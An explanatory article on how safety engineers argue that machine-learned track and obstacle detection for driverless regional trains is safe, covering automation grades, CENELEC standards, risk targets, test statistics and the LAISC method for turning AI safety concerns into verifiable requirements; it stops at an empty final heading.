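# Assuring machine-learned perception in driverless trains: label errors, synthetic data and robustness

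## What must a driverless train perceive, and why do railway safety standards not fit learned software?

A driverless train runs automatically, with nobody in the driver's cab. Metro operators have used such trains for years. On ordinary railway lines, which cross roads and pass through woods and villages, driverless operation is still mostly a subject of research, because someone or something has to watch the line ahead. Engineers want to use machine-learned software for this, which learns from large numbers of example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Railway safety standards were developed for software with written rules, so a company seeking approval for a driverless regional train has to argue, with evidence, that learned software is safe enough for passenger service.

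### What the driver watches for

Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4 on a scale called the Grade of Automation (GoA). The table combines the simplified definitions in the paper *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) with the division of tasks in *safe.trAIn*, a 2025 keynote by Marc Zeller of Siemens.

| Grade | Who or what drives | Who or what watches the line | Who or what handles emergencies |
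|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, by signals, with a technical safeguard against overlooked signals | Driver | Driver or attendant |
| GoA2 | Technical system accelerates and brakes; driver stays in the cab | Driver | Driver or attendant |
| GoA3 | Technical system | Technical system | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 | Technical system | Technical system | Control centre or automatic functions |

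At GoA2 a computer may do all the accelerating and braking, but a person still looks out of the front window. From GoA3, the train must keep this lookout itself. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (*RailGoerl24*, 2025) describe one of the driver's main tasks as monitoring the danger zone of the train's path, predicting collisions and acting on the predictions. They regard this as the hardest task to automate and the one blocking GoA3 and GoA4.

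Zeller lists two groups that a driverless train must perceive: heavy obstacles that could injure passengers in a collision (trees, rocks, cars, lorries, other trains, floods, landslides), and people on the track whom the train could injure or kill, such as workers, trespassers and playing children. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) state the same needs as safety goals. The system must recognise dangerous objects in the clearance envelope, the space around the train that must be kept free. It must also recognise people in that envelope or in the zone beside it, where a passing train's suction can pull them in. A further goal, to avoid unjustified emergency braking, conflicts with these, because software that braked for every possible hazard would miss nobody but would make it impossible to run a timetable.

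Formal railway safety assessments cover only accidents and leave out people who enter the track with suicidal intent. As Tagiew and colleagues point out, investigators can establish intent only afterwards, if at all, so the distinction is of no use to a developer, whose detector has to find everyone regardless of intent.

### Why metros could do without it

By March 2018 there were 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, according to figures that Herrmann and colleagues cite. Most of these metros avoid the problem of perception by closing off the line, so they don't offer a solution that can simply be transferred to the main line. Tagiew and colleagues note that the trade calls them "horizontal lifts". The trains run in tunnels and other enclosed spaces where nobody is supposed to be, so the operator needs no person detection and no onboard cameras with image-recognition software. The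 Nuremberg underground, for instance, has a bracket just above the rail that folds back when it strikes something, which shows only whether a collision has already happened.

An open line has level crossings, unfenced track and trees within falling distance. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that fully automated operation is not yet the state of the art on such lines. The one exception they name is the mining company Rio Tinto's railway in Australia, where freight trains 2.4 kilometres long run at GoA4. Driverless metros are of little help as a precedent for passenger trains in Europe. Thomas and Conrad judge that, because metros run in a protected environment, they are not comparable enough to serve as the reference system against which an operator could show that a main-line train is acceptably safe.

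Programmers also cannot easily write rules for keeping a lookout. Nobody has a formula for what a person looks like from a moving cab when that person is crouching in low sun, half hidden by a bush. Zeller therefore assumes that, at the current state of the art, only machine learning is adequate for detecting obstacles in open surroundings.

### The track detector and its scores

The safe.trAIn project, a German research effort that Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, designed a perception system for a driverless regional train that includes a track detector. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the detector as a model that takes a camera image and returns a mask of the same size, in which each pixel is 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 otherwise. In the architecture that Zeller shows, it works alongside object detectors fed by cameras and lidar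 (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a position estimate from satellite navigation and a digital map. The system must locate the track to distinguish a lorry on the line, which is an emergency, from one parked harmlessly beside it.

The track detector is a neural network, essentially a long sequence of multiplications and additions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers train it on labelled data, which consists of images in which an annotator has marked the track. The training algorithm compares the network's mask with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers also use labels to test the network, comparing its masks with the labels on images kept out of training to estimate how well it will do on new scenes.

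The usual score for such a mask is Intersection over Union (IoU), the area where the prediction and the label overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, in an image of 100 pixels, an annotator marks 10 as track. The network also marks 10, and 8 of them match the label. The total area is 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 pixels, so the IoU is 8/12, or about 0.67. Counting correct pixels would overstate the network's performance, since 96 of the 100 are right. A network that marked nothing would still get 90 pixels right, but its IoU would be 0. The mean IoU over many images or classes is called mIoU.

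Detectors that draw boxes around objects have a different score, mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box reaches a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision against recall, which lies between 0 and 1, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

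A test score can be interpreted only alongside the conditions to which it applies. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies those conditions: the lines, speeds, weather, light and objects for which the designers intend the system to work. If the ODD includes fog, a test on sunny images alone does not show that the system works across the whole ODD.

An assurance case brings all this together. Practitioners call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Schnitzer and colleagues, following the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, define it as a reasoned and auditable document that supports a top-level claim and includes the argument, the underlying evidence and the explicit assumptions. For the track detector, the top-level claim might be that it finds the track reliably enough on a given regional line. The argument splits this into smaller claims, for example that the labels in the test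 set are accurate. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a record of how many labels a second person checked and what they found. An assessor can challenge any step of the case, either because the evidence is poor or because good evidence doesn't support the claim above it.

### What the railway standards require

Three European standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, govern this kind of work. The general one, EN 50126, has two parts. The first defines a process for specifying a system's reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and for demonstrating that the system achieves them, over its whole life, according to the abstract published by the Norwegian standards body NEK (2017). The second gives methods for deriving safety requirements and apportioning them to subsystems, according to a separate NEK abstract (2017). In practice,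 a developer identifies the hazards, assesses the risks, works out how much to reduce them, and gives each electronic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Functions whose failure poses a greater risk get a higher level.

The second standard, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), concerns the evidence for acceptance. It replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026 and sets out the structure and content of the safety case, including a technical safety report, and the acceptance process that follows. It formally covers electronic systems for signalling. A camera system that detects children on the track is not signalling in any ordinary sense, but railway engineers do use EN 50129 for the form of a safety case.

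Railway software has its own standard, CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023), which replaces EN 50128 and covers both on-board and signalling software. Conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by 30 October 2026. The introduction acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that safety-related software of even moderate complexity is free of faults. The standard therefore relies on a disciplined development process, with stricter techniques at higher safety integrity levels, to build confidence in the software.

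The process is easiest to see in conventional software. A requirement might state that the train shall brake if it exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h. This meets CENELEC's demand that specifications be complete, clear, precise, unequivocal and verifiable. A designer assigns the requirement to a component, a programmer writes the comparison, and a tester tries values just below, at and just above that threshold. Another engineer can trace the requirement to the line of code and the test, and trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. Such traceability is highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. From SIL 1 upwards, the developer must also measure code coverage, which is how much of the program the tests have exercised. If testers cannot practicably reach some of the code, the developer must analyse it instead.

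The table of architecture techniques lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "NR", positively not recommended, at all four SILs. A developer may still use them but must record the rationale in the quality assurance plan, and the assessor may accept a justified choice. For the approved combinations of techniques, an assessor checks only that the developer applied them correctly.

CENELEC gives the reasons in Annex C, which is guidance rather than a requirement. It lists four challenges that it calls "hard" because neither existing techniques nor those under development give confidence of a solution. First, the training data must be complete and accurate enough that any situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to arise in practice. Second, the trained software is difficult to verify because its structure cannot be analysed. Third, validation must show that a statistical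 approximation has captured the right function, including in cases that nobody specified beforehand. Fourth, small changes to an image can completely change the network's output, because the network relies on correlations rather than causes.

Under the annex, the usual software requirements still apply to the training algorithm, the program that holds the model, and the platform on which the trained network runs, because all three are conventional software. The difficulty is confined to the learned part, which finds the track.

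The revision now under way is unlikely to change much for developers. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a draft amendment released for comment in April 2026, reworks the passage on AI but adds no technical requirements, and much of the new guidance concerns AI tools that help people develop software. The Estonian standards body's summary of the amendment's aims, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), refers to acknowledging AI in areas that are not safety-critical, whereas perception at GoA3 is safety-critical.

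### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The most precise account of the mismatch between railway safety standards and learned software comes from aviation, whose software standard, DO-178C, rests on the same ideas. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the standard's objectives and found three problems, which Thomas and Conrad have since applied to railway perception.

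The first is traceability. A training algorithm rather than a programmer sets a network's weights, and no one can say which of them implement a requirement such as "mark the track when snow covers the sleepers", because every weight contributes a little to every output. The CENELEC standard EN 50716 requires developers to show that any element they cannot trace has no bearing on safety. They cannot show this for the track detector, because its whole safety function depends on untraceable elements.

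Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the aviation version of one possible workaround for this problem, which is to treat the weights as configuration data, like a table of speed limits loaded into a standard program. The developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which is practical for a short table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

Code coverage fails for another reason. In the speed example, a test at 3 km/h over the limit never reaches the braking instruction, and the coverage figure reveals the omission. A network has almost no such branches, so every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, whether it shows a clear track or a fallen tree. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. The developer can thus meet the formal objective with one photograph,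 but the result is worthless as evidence. The other kind of coverage, which measures whether every requirement has a test, runs into the traceability problem again because the detailed requirements exist only in the weights, where no one can read them.

Verification is the third problem. In a conventional project, colleagues read the specification and the design to find mistakes and contradictions. They cannot review a neural network's several million numbers this way. According to both papers, tests with data sets can do part of this job. These tests show how the network behaved on the images in the set, but not why.

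Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that learned software of low criticality can satisfy DO-178C if its developer follows a suitable workflow. Their result is for Level D, the second lowest of the standard's five levels, which is exempt from the objectives for detailed requirements. It does not carry over to functions whose failure could kill, because these must meet those objectives.

As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad take up a proposal to divide the ODD into many narrow micro-ODDs, each with its own requirement. One might cover, for example, a straight single track in light rain at dusk. The developer can then check that the training data represent each micro-ODD and that the network performs well on it, which roughly restores the chain from requirement to test. There is still no generally accepted measure of structural coverage for neural networks. Thomas and Conrad estimate that with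 steps like these, a learned component might reach the lowest category of integrity, or perhaps an initial safety integrity level. They consider this too low for most safety-critical uses without further safeguards in the surrounding system. The approach also requires a complete list of micro-ODDs, and completeness cannot be guaranteed on an open railway line.

### Data in place of a specification

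The three problems stem from what safety researchers call the semantic gap, the discrepancy between the functionality people intend and the functionality they have specified. Schnitzer and colleagues trace it to two causes. First, developers do not set the network's parameters and cannot follow its decisions once it is finished, so they cannot guarantee that it will behave as intended in every situation. Second, the surroundings are too complex to describe adequately, and researchers have not yet settled how much detail a description needs. Closing the gap by testing soon becomes impractical. If ten features of a scene can each take five values, collecting just one image of each combination requires 5¹⁰ images, or nearly ten million.

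The gap between the written requirement and its intended meaning is narrow for the speed limit, since the sentence contains nearly all that its author meant. It is much wider for the track detector, because "mark the track" specifies very little and the rest of the meaning is in the examples. Thomas and Conrad write that developers document perception requirements implicitly in the data sets they use to train and verify the component, rather than refining them into detailed written requirements.

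Errors in the data used to train and test a network can be safety defects. Schnitzer and colleagues, who developed a method for turning general concerns about AI into checkable requirements, treat inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness as especially critical for the driverless train. If annotators regularly leave out the far end of the track, the developers are in effect asking the network to leave it out too, and a test set with the same omission will count that as correct.

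The other two arise from a shortage of the images that matter most. Accidents and near-accidents are rare, so ordinary running produces many pictures of empty track and hardly any of a person in front of the train. Staging such scenes is dangerous, so when Tagiew and colleagues filmed volunteers on the tracks of a test centre in Görlitz, including children, a person lying across the rails and someone in a kangaroo costume, they only let the locomotive move away from the actors. The resulting 12,205 images, with 33,556 labelled persons, are a real gain for a field with few open data sets. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the motion is the reverse of what a camera on an approaching train would record, which is a problem for software that follows a scene over time. All the recordings were made on a single day in April, and none at night.

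Developers who need images of a child on the line in the dark, in fog or through a dirty lens will mostly have to create them by simulation, by altering real photographs or with a generative model. The network may respond differently to these synthetic images than to the real scene, a problem known as the reality gap. This also makes the results of robustness tests uncertain, because much of the test material consists of images with artificial fog or darkness.

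## How reliable does the perception have to be?

No detector will find every obstacle, so an assurance case has to state how often the detector may fail. European law gives no figure for obstacle detection, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the kinds of argument a company may use to show that a risk is acceptable. Researchers have used these arguments to propose several targets, which are hard to reconcile.

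### Three ways to accept a risk

The regulation covers every significant change to the railway, and taking the driver out of the cab is clearly one. The company responsible, called the proposer, has to identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can apply a code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. Under Annex I, the proposer chooses which method to use (European Commission, 2013). An independent body assesses the work but may not impose a method.

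A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a particular hazard when correctly applied. If the railway industry widely recognises the code and it fits the hazard, the proposer need not analyse the risk further. This would be the easiest route, but Thomas and Conrad find no universal rules for safety-critical learned software in railways or any other industry. The regulation lets a proposer justify a less recognised code to the assessment body, so a company could borrow one from road vehicles, such as ISO/PAS 8800. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland's final report on its part in safe.trAIn, Röhrig (2025) considers this possible in principle. The company would then have to prove, for its own case, that the borrowed measures are effective enough for the safety integrity level it needs, so the code would save it very little work.

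For a comparison, the proposer needs a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in service. It must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. The proposer can then derive safety requirements from the reference system's safety records. Closed-off metros are ruled out, so the main candidate is the human driver.

Explicit risk estimation is the usual choice for innovative changes. The proposer estimates how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be, and compares the result with a criterion from European or national law. Harmonised design targets also apply to failures of technical systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) defines their terms. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce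 the risk further once the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷.

"Directly" means without any additional failure, and the proposer may use a less demanding target if other barriers provide the same level of safety. The right target is therefore open to argument, since a detector that detects nothing causes no collision while the line is clear. Besides meeting the numerical target, the proposer must control systematic faults through processes defined in commonly acknowledged standards. Röhrig observes that developers can uncover the systematic errors of learned software only by testing, whereas with conventional software they can also prevent them or find them by analysis. The lack of a suitable standard, which rules out using a code of practice, is therefore an obstacle here too.

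### Targets from risk analysis

Railway engineers tie each safety integrity level (SIL) to a band of tolerable hazard rates. SIL 1 corresponds to a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each higher level divides the limit by ten. SIL 3 therefore means fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or fewer than one every 1,100 years of continuous running.

The most detailed targets for automated driving come from Braband and colleagues (2023) and, as Thomas and Conrad report, range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, depending on the function. Braband had earlier set out a method for the German research project ATO-RISK that does not need the large amounts of accident data required for a fully numerical analysis. The analyst takes one protective function, such as detecting obstacles, and considers what kind of accident would follow if it failed. The analyst then gives credit for barriers (circumstances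 or safeguards that make the accident less likely or less severe) and reads the tolerable hazard rate from a risk score matrix. The same function can have different SILs depending on the train's speed and the barriers present.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) adopts 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3, as the tolerable rate of missed obstacles for a driverless freight train. Its reason is that a collision with a freight train puts fewer people at risk than one with a passenger train. It also cites ATO-RISK, which treats SIL 3 as the strictest level needed and describes conditions under which a lower level might be enough.

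The safe.trAIn project preferred to use an event tree rather than simply adopt the ATO-RISK results. In an event tree, the analyst starts from an event, such as a person stepping onto the track, and assigns a probability to each thing that can go right or wrong afterwards. Röhrig explains that the risk score matrix appears only in a German draft standard and has little standing elsewhere in Europe. The matrix's treatment of barriers also relies partly on periodic tests that reveal whether a safeguard has broken. Such tests suit components that wear out, but a neural network that misses a crouching person today already had that flaw when it was installed.

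An event tree uses the probability that perception fails when an obstacle is present, which is a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Thomas and Conrad report that the safe.trAIn project considers a PFD of 1% appropriate. They attribute the figure to "additional considerations" extending the work of Braband and colleagues but do not give the derivation, which an assessor would need to see. Röhrig, whose company examined the project's trial safety case, lists the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds among the points where the argument was not yet convincing.

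Comparing an hourly rate with a PFD requires knowing how often the train meets an obstacle. If this happens once every 10,000 operating hours, a detector with a PFD of 1% would miss one obstacle per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour), ten times the rate Gleirscher and colleagues allow. If it happens once every 100,000 hours, the same detector would just meet their limit. The regulation requires estimates robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the requirements. Setting a PFD target therefore requires good data on how often people, trees and vehicles get in the way of trains on the line in question.

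### The driver as a yardstick

Comparison with the driver avoids much of this, at least in theory. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, make the legal case for it. The regulation excludes human operators from the term "technical system" but defines a reference system simply as a system, which leaves room for a driver to be one. It also requires only similar functions, so a developer can compare the system with the driver one function at a time and need not reproduce a whole human mind. Specialists broadly agree that a colour camera and the human eye are similar interfaces. The comparison is harder for a system built on other sensors, and the proposer would have to use a different reference system or one of the other two kinds of argument.

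Estimates of how reliable drivers are conflict. A simple approach assumes one human error per thousand hours of driving (10⁻³ per hour), which Thomas and Conrad think would lead to comparatively high safety targets for a perception system. They contrast this with an analysis of accident data by Lahneche and colleagues (2024), in which drivers could avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Tagiew and Balaji give the figure as 28.43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.70% to 39.80%. It falls to 11.81% across all visibility conditions.

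These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An hourly error rate counts a driver's mistakes, whereas the accident data also include collisions in which an alert driver saw the obstacle at once but the train could not stop in time. Detection distances that Tagiew and Balaji collected from earlier studies show how often this must happen. The last column below assumes that the train brakes at 1 m/s² from the moment of detection, so a real driver, who needs time to react, would do worse.

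| Object | Median distance at detection | Highest speed from which the train can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 102 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 88 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 79 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | under 60 m | under 39 km/h |
| Fallen rock (Japanese accident records) | 30 m | 28 km/h |

The accident figure is not directly comparable with safe.trAIn's 1% target, which covers perception alone. Read as a failure rate on demand, the accident figure would be about 70%, a much laxer target, but it also includes the physics of braking. A fair comparison needs the share of visible obstacles that drivers fail to notice, which nobody has published.

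The research project ATO-Sense put 43 qualified drivers in two simulators and had them sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres across, on or beside a straight track. The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead, with the train travelling at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements of reaction time and distance, but neither the cleaned data nor the project report includes the number of cubes the drivers missed. The results probably overstate how well drivers detect obstacles, because the participants knew that cubes would appear and met several in half an hour, whereas a driver in service may go for months without seeing anything on the line. Safety records would be more realistic, but railway operators are reluctant to publish them. The region behind the 28% figure is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether its lines resemble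 their own.

Even if drivers' performance could be measured perfectly, it may be the wrong thing to measure. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the British railway, most of them current or former drivers. The interviewees described learning a new route over weeks or months, until they knew the signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres in advance, and relying on signallers and guards throughout. Interviews with eight people recruited through a drivers' union cannot show how well drivers perform, but they do describe what the job involves. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, add that a driver may hear a rail break. A camera that matched the driver's eyesight would do none of this, so replacing the driver with one could make the railway as a whole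 less safe.

Average miss rates can also hide new hazards. People understand that a driver may miss someone in dark clothing at night, and they can plan for it. A network with the same miss rate might overlook a person in plain daylight because of an unusual posture, a hazard that the human reference does not cover.

There are still serious arguments for using human performance as the yardstick. The public already accepts the safety of trains with drivers, and a target far above human performance could keep out a system that would prevent some of today's deaths. One of Hunter's interviewees said that people who cannot take the train will take the car, which is more dangerous. Human performance also gives developers a definite target to plan for. Tagiew and Balaji note that the target determines how much data developers need and what it will cost. Human performance seems most useful as a minimum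 for each separate function, with explicit risk estimation for whatever the comparison leaves out.

The German document DIN SPEC 91516 is meant to provide a firmer basis for using human driving performance to specify AI in automatic train operation. In 2025 Thomas and Conrad described it as current work by a temporary standards group, while Tagiew and Balaji hoped that the simulator data would help turn it into a full standard. Until the miss rate is known, it will be easier for such a standard to specify how to measure drivers' performance than to set a target.

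### The 120 km/h limit

Braking distances also affect which trains could go driverless first. In a thought experiment, Haxthausen and colleagues assessed a design for an autonomous train against ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. They concluded that certification was feasible for freight trains, metros and trams but not for high-speed passenger trains, because obstacle detection works reliably only up to about 120 km/h.

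Some such limit is plausible because a train must detect obstacles at least as far away as its braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. Braking at 1 m/s², a train needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h, 990 metres from 160 km/h and 2.4 kilometres from 250 km/h. The specific limit of 120 km/h reflects where the published evidence ended, not a measured drop in performance. In their later paper, Gleirscher and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier one, explain in a footnote that nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. A developer with good data from 160 km/h could therefore raise the limit.

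For the same reason, staying below 120 km/h does not make a train certifiable. A regional passenger train might run slowly enough, but it is not in the classes that Haxthausen and colleagues considered, and the argument that a freight collision endangers fewer people does not apply to it. The hazard rate that Gleirscher and colleagues calculate for their freight train also depends on redundant channels failing independently.

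There is little sign that newer sensors have changed this. In AutomatedTrain, a joint railway and industry project in Germany, engineers are working on the safety design of the latest generation of sensors for obstacle detection. According to *Umfeldwahrnehmung für fahrerlose Bereit- und Abstellfahrten* (2025), an article on the project, nobody had yet developed sensors specifically for this task on main lines, so the engineers use components made for other purposes. They are designing for driverless runs to and from the sidings where trains are parked, and leave journeys on the open line to later projects. The project may well produce better hardware, but it does not provide failure rates at 160 km/h. Writing in September 2025, Röhrig knew of no system that fully takes over obstacle detection from the driver.

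### How many tests would show a PFD of 1%?

To fill the gap, a developer has to measure a failure rate. For a PFD, the unit of measurement is the demand: one encounter with an obstacle, in which perception either responds in time or fails. If the true PFD is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 1%, the developer needs enough demands that a detector with a PFD of exactly 1% would pass no more than one time in twenty:

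0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

This means 299 demands without a failure. If the detector fails once, the test needs 473 demands, and if it fails twice, 628. A developer would be wise to aim for a PFD well below the target, because a detector with a true PFD of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-demand test. Even at 0.1%, ten times better than required, it would fail the test about one time in four.

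By the same reasoning, nobody can demonstrate an hourly target by test runs alone. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of continuous running by a hundred trains. A test programme could feasibly demonstrate a target of 1% per demand, which is a strong practical argument for using that target.

The public data are not enough for this, however. OSDaR23, an open German railway dataset, has 45 annotated sequences from cameras, lidar and radar. If each sequence counted as one independent demand and the detector handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on the PFD would be 1 − 0.05^(1/45), or about 6.4%. A detector with a perfect score on the whole dataset could therefore still miss one obstacle in sixteen. Even this bound is optimistic, because a sequence with nothing on the track is not a demand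 on an obstacle detector.

Video frames from the same sequence can't be counted as separate trials, because the formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Consecutive frames show the same person against the same bush in the same light, from a metre or two closer. A detector that misses the person in one frame will very probably miss them in the next, and a successful detection is also likely to be repeated. If each sequence had 100 frames, counting them all as independent successes would give 4,500 successes and an unjustified PFD bound of 0.07%. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ the correlation within it. With 100 frames per sequence and a correlation of 0.8, the 4,500 frames are equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

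Per-frame averages are also the wrong measure of safety, because two detectors can have the same average but differ in whether they find an obstacle in time. If a detector misses an obstacle in a random 10% of frames, the train may still stop in time because the detector finds it in the rest. If a detector finds 99% of all labelled people but misses one particular person in every frame, the train will hit that person.

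Whole sequences can also depend on one another if they come from the same line, afternoon or camera. The Görlitz images, for example, all come from one site on one day. A good result in one set of conditions also does not carry over to another. If the safety claim has to hold separately in ten parts of the operational design domain, such as fog, darkness and low sun, the developer needs 299 demands in each, or 2,990 altogether.

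Gleirscher and colleagues regard plain random sampling as unsuitable for very small error probabilities because it takes too many images. They propose a different test, which first divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Any image in a class can be changed gradually into any other without the network failing to recognise the obstacle along the way. The testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has come up at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, and with 100 equally common classes it takes about 519 draws on average, or more if some classes are rare. If a substantial number of images fit into no class, the network has blind spots, and the developers retrain it and start again.

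This test is designed to find kinds of obstacle that the network cannot detect, whereas a failure rate only measures how often it fails. But the test requires a large database of obstacles on tracks from which the developer can draw independent samples, and railways do not have one. Independence therefore has to be ensured when the data is collected. Röhrig reports the same difficulty from safe.trAIn, where the limited number of tests and doubts about how representative they were made it problematic to apply the measured error rate to real operation. Counting failures also requires correct labels, and a single wrong label can decide the result of a test that allows no failures.

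## How does a general worry about machine learning become a requirement that can be checked?

Even 299 encounters without a failure would prove little if the labels were wrong or the test images came from the same few sequences as the training images. An assurance case therefore also needs evidence about the typical ways learned models go wrong, which safety researchers call AI safety concerns. A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test, and most of the work is turning it into a statement that an assessor can accept or reject.

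### From nine concerns to 22

The approach comes from the car industry. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), by four engineers at the supplier Bosch, lists nine concerns about neural networks in automated driving. It defines a concern as an underlying issue that may harm the safety of a system. A concern leaves a weakness in the network, and particular circumstances then trigger a wrong output. For the track detector, the concern might be training data with hardly any snow. The weakness is that the network recognises snow-covered rails poorly, the trigger is a snowfall, and the wrong output is a mask that follows a farm track instead of the railway. Other concerns, such as the opacity of the network, make weaknesses hard to find.

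Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that tackling wrong outputs directly is not enough, because the same wrong output can have several causes, each with its own remedy. A car may overlook a stop sign because an attacker has put a sticker on it, or because the training data did not include that type of sign. Adding pictures of unusual signs would help only in the second case. Abrecht and colleagues add that concerns carry over from one project to another, whereas remedies have to suit a particular system. This is why a list of concerns written for cars could serve as a starting point for a train.

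After feedback from other engineers, the Bosch group expanded the nine concerns to fourteen. Six stayed the same, two grew, and the concern about unrepresentative data became four. The two new ones cover side effects of choices made in building the model, and mismatches between what the developers intended, what they specified and what the network learned. The safe.trAIn project worked from the same original list but ended up with 22 concerns, which Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, set out in full. The three weaknesses that matter most here appear under different names:

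| Weakness | Bosch, 2020 | Bosch, 2024 | safe.trAIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Inaccurate data labels |
| Synthetic data differ from real data | No separate entry | Domain mismatch | Problems with synthetic data |
| Performance drops in bad conditions | Brittleness | Brittleness | Lack of robustness |

The two longer lists only partly overlap. The 22 entries in the safe.trAIn list include hardware problems, untrustworthy data sources and poor documentation, none of which has a separate entry in the Bosch list. Unlike the safe.trAIn list, the Bosch list has a separate entry for performance scores that ignore safety, for example by counting a pedestrian missed at 500 metres as heavily as one missed directly in front of the car.

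### The four steps of LAISC

Schnitzer and colleagues developed the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns (LAISC) in safe.trAIn as a method for turning such a list into an argument.

A team of AI specialists, railway experts and safety engineers first goes through the published lists of concerns and keeps those that apply. A project that doesn't use synthetic data can drop the concern about it, and a team that discovers a new problem should add it to the list.

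The team then breaks each concern into goals that fit the application. Fog, for example, matters to a train on an open line but not to a vehicle inside a factory. Nobody can usefully measure robustness in general, so the team keeps dividing until each goal covers something a tester can measure, such as how well the track detector works in fog.

Each goal leads to at least one verifiable requirement (VR), which the evidence either meets or does not. The developers then apply metrics and mitigation measures at the appropriate stage of the life cycle. For example, they check labels while preparing the data, but can observe changes in the operating environment only once the train is running. If a result falls short, they correct the problem and measure again until the detector meets every requirement.

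In one branch of the argument for the track detector, the team claims that the detector is safe enough for its line partly because it does not suffer from a lack of robustness. The team supports this with the goal that the detector copes with the adverse conditions in its ODD, including fog. The corresponding requirement is that its mIoU on a set of foggy images reaches a value fixed in advance, and the evidence is a test report. If the score is too low, the developers might add foggy images to the training data and test again. An assessor can object to any of these steps, for example by asking whether the images look like real fog or whether the required mIoU is high enough.

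Willers and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly test on the same images end up tuning the network to them, so the score overstates how well the network will do on other images. A team that repeats the LAISC loop five times on one set of foggy images may meet the requirement without making the detector much better in fog. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a separate set of images that the developers never see.

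Schnitzer and colleagues record all this in a table. Their published extract has ten rows for three concerns; these are three of the rows, with the requirements in words:

| AI safety concern | Life-cycle stage | Goal | Verifiable requirement | Metric or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | Data collection and preparation | A quality-assured labelling process | A test covers the annotators' knowledge of the guideline | Annotator knowledge test |
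| Problems with synthetic data | Data collection and preparation | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference in mIoU stays within a set limit | Reality gap performance test |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Robustness to natural variation | mIoU reaches a set value in each condition | Tests on altered images |

A complete table would also have a column for the system component and many rows. Engineers can filter it to see, for instance, everything due during data collection. The format follows the annex tables of IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, so it should be familiar to a railway assessor.

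### Numbers, signatures and who sets the threshold

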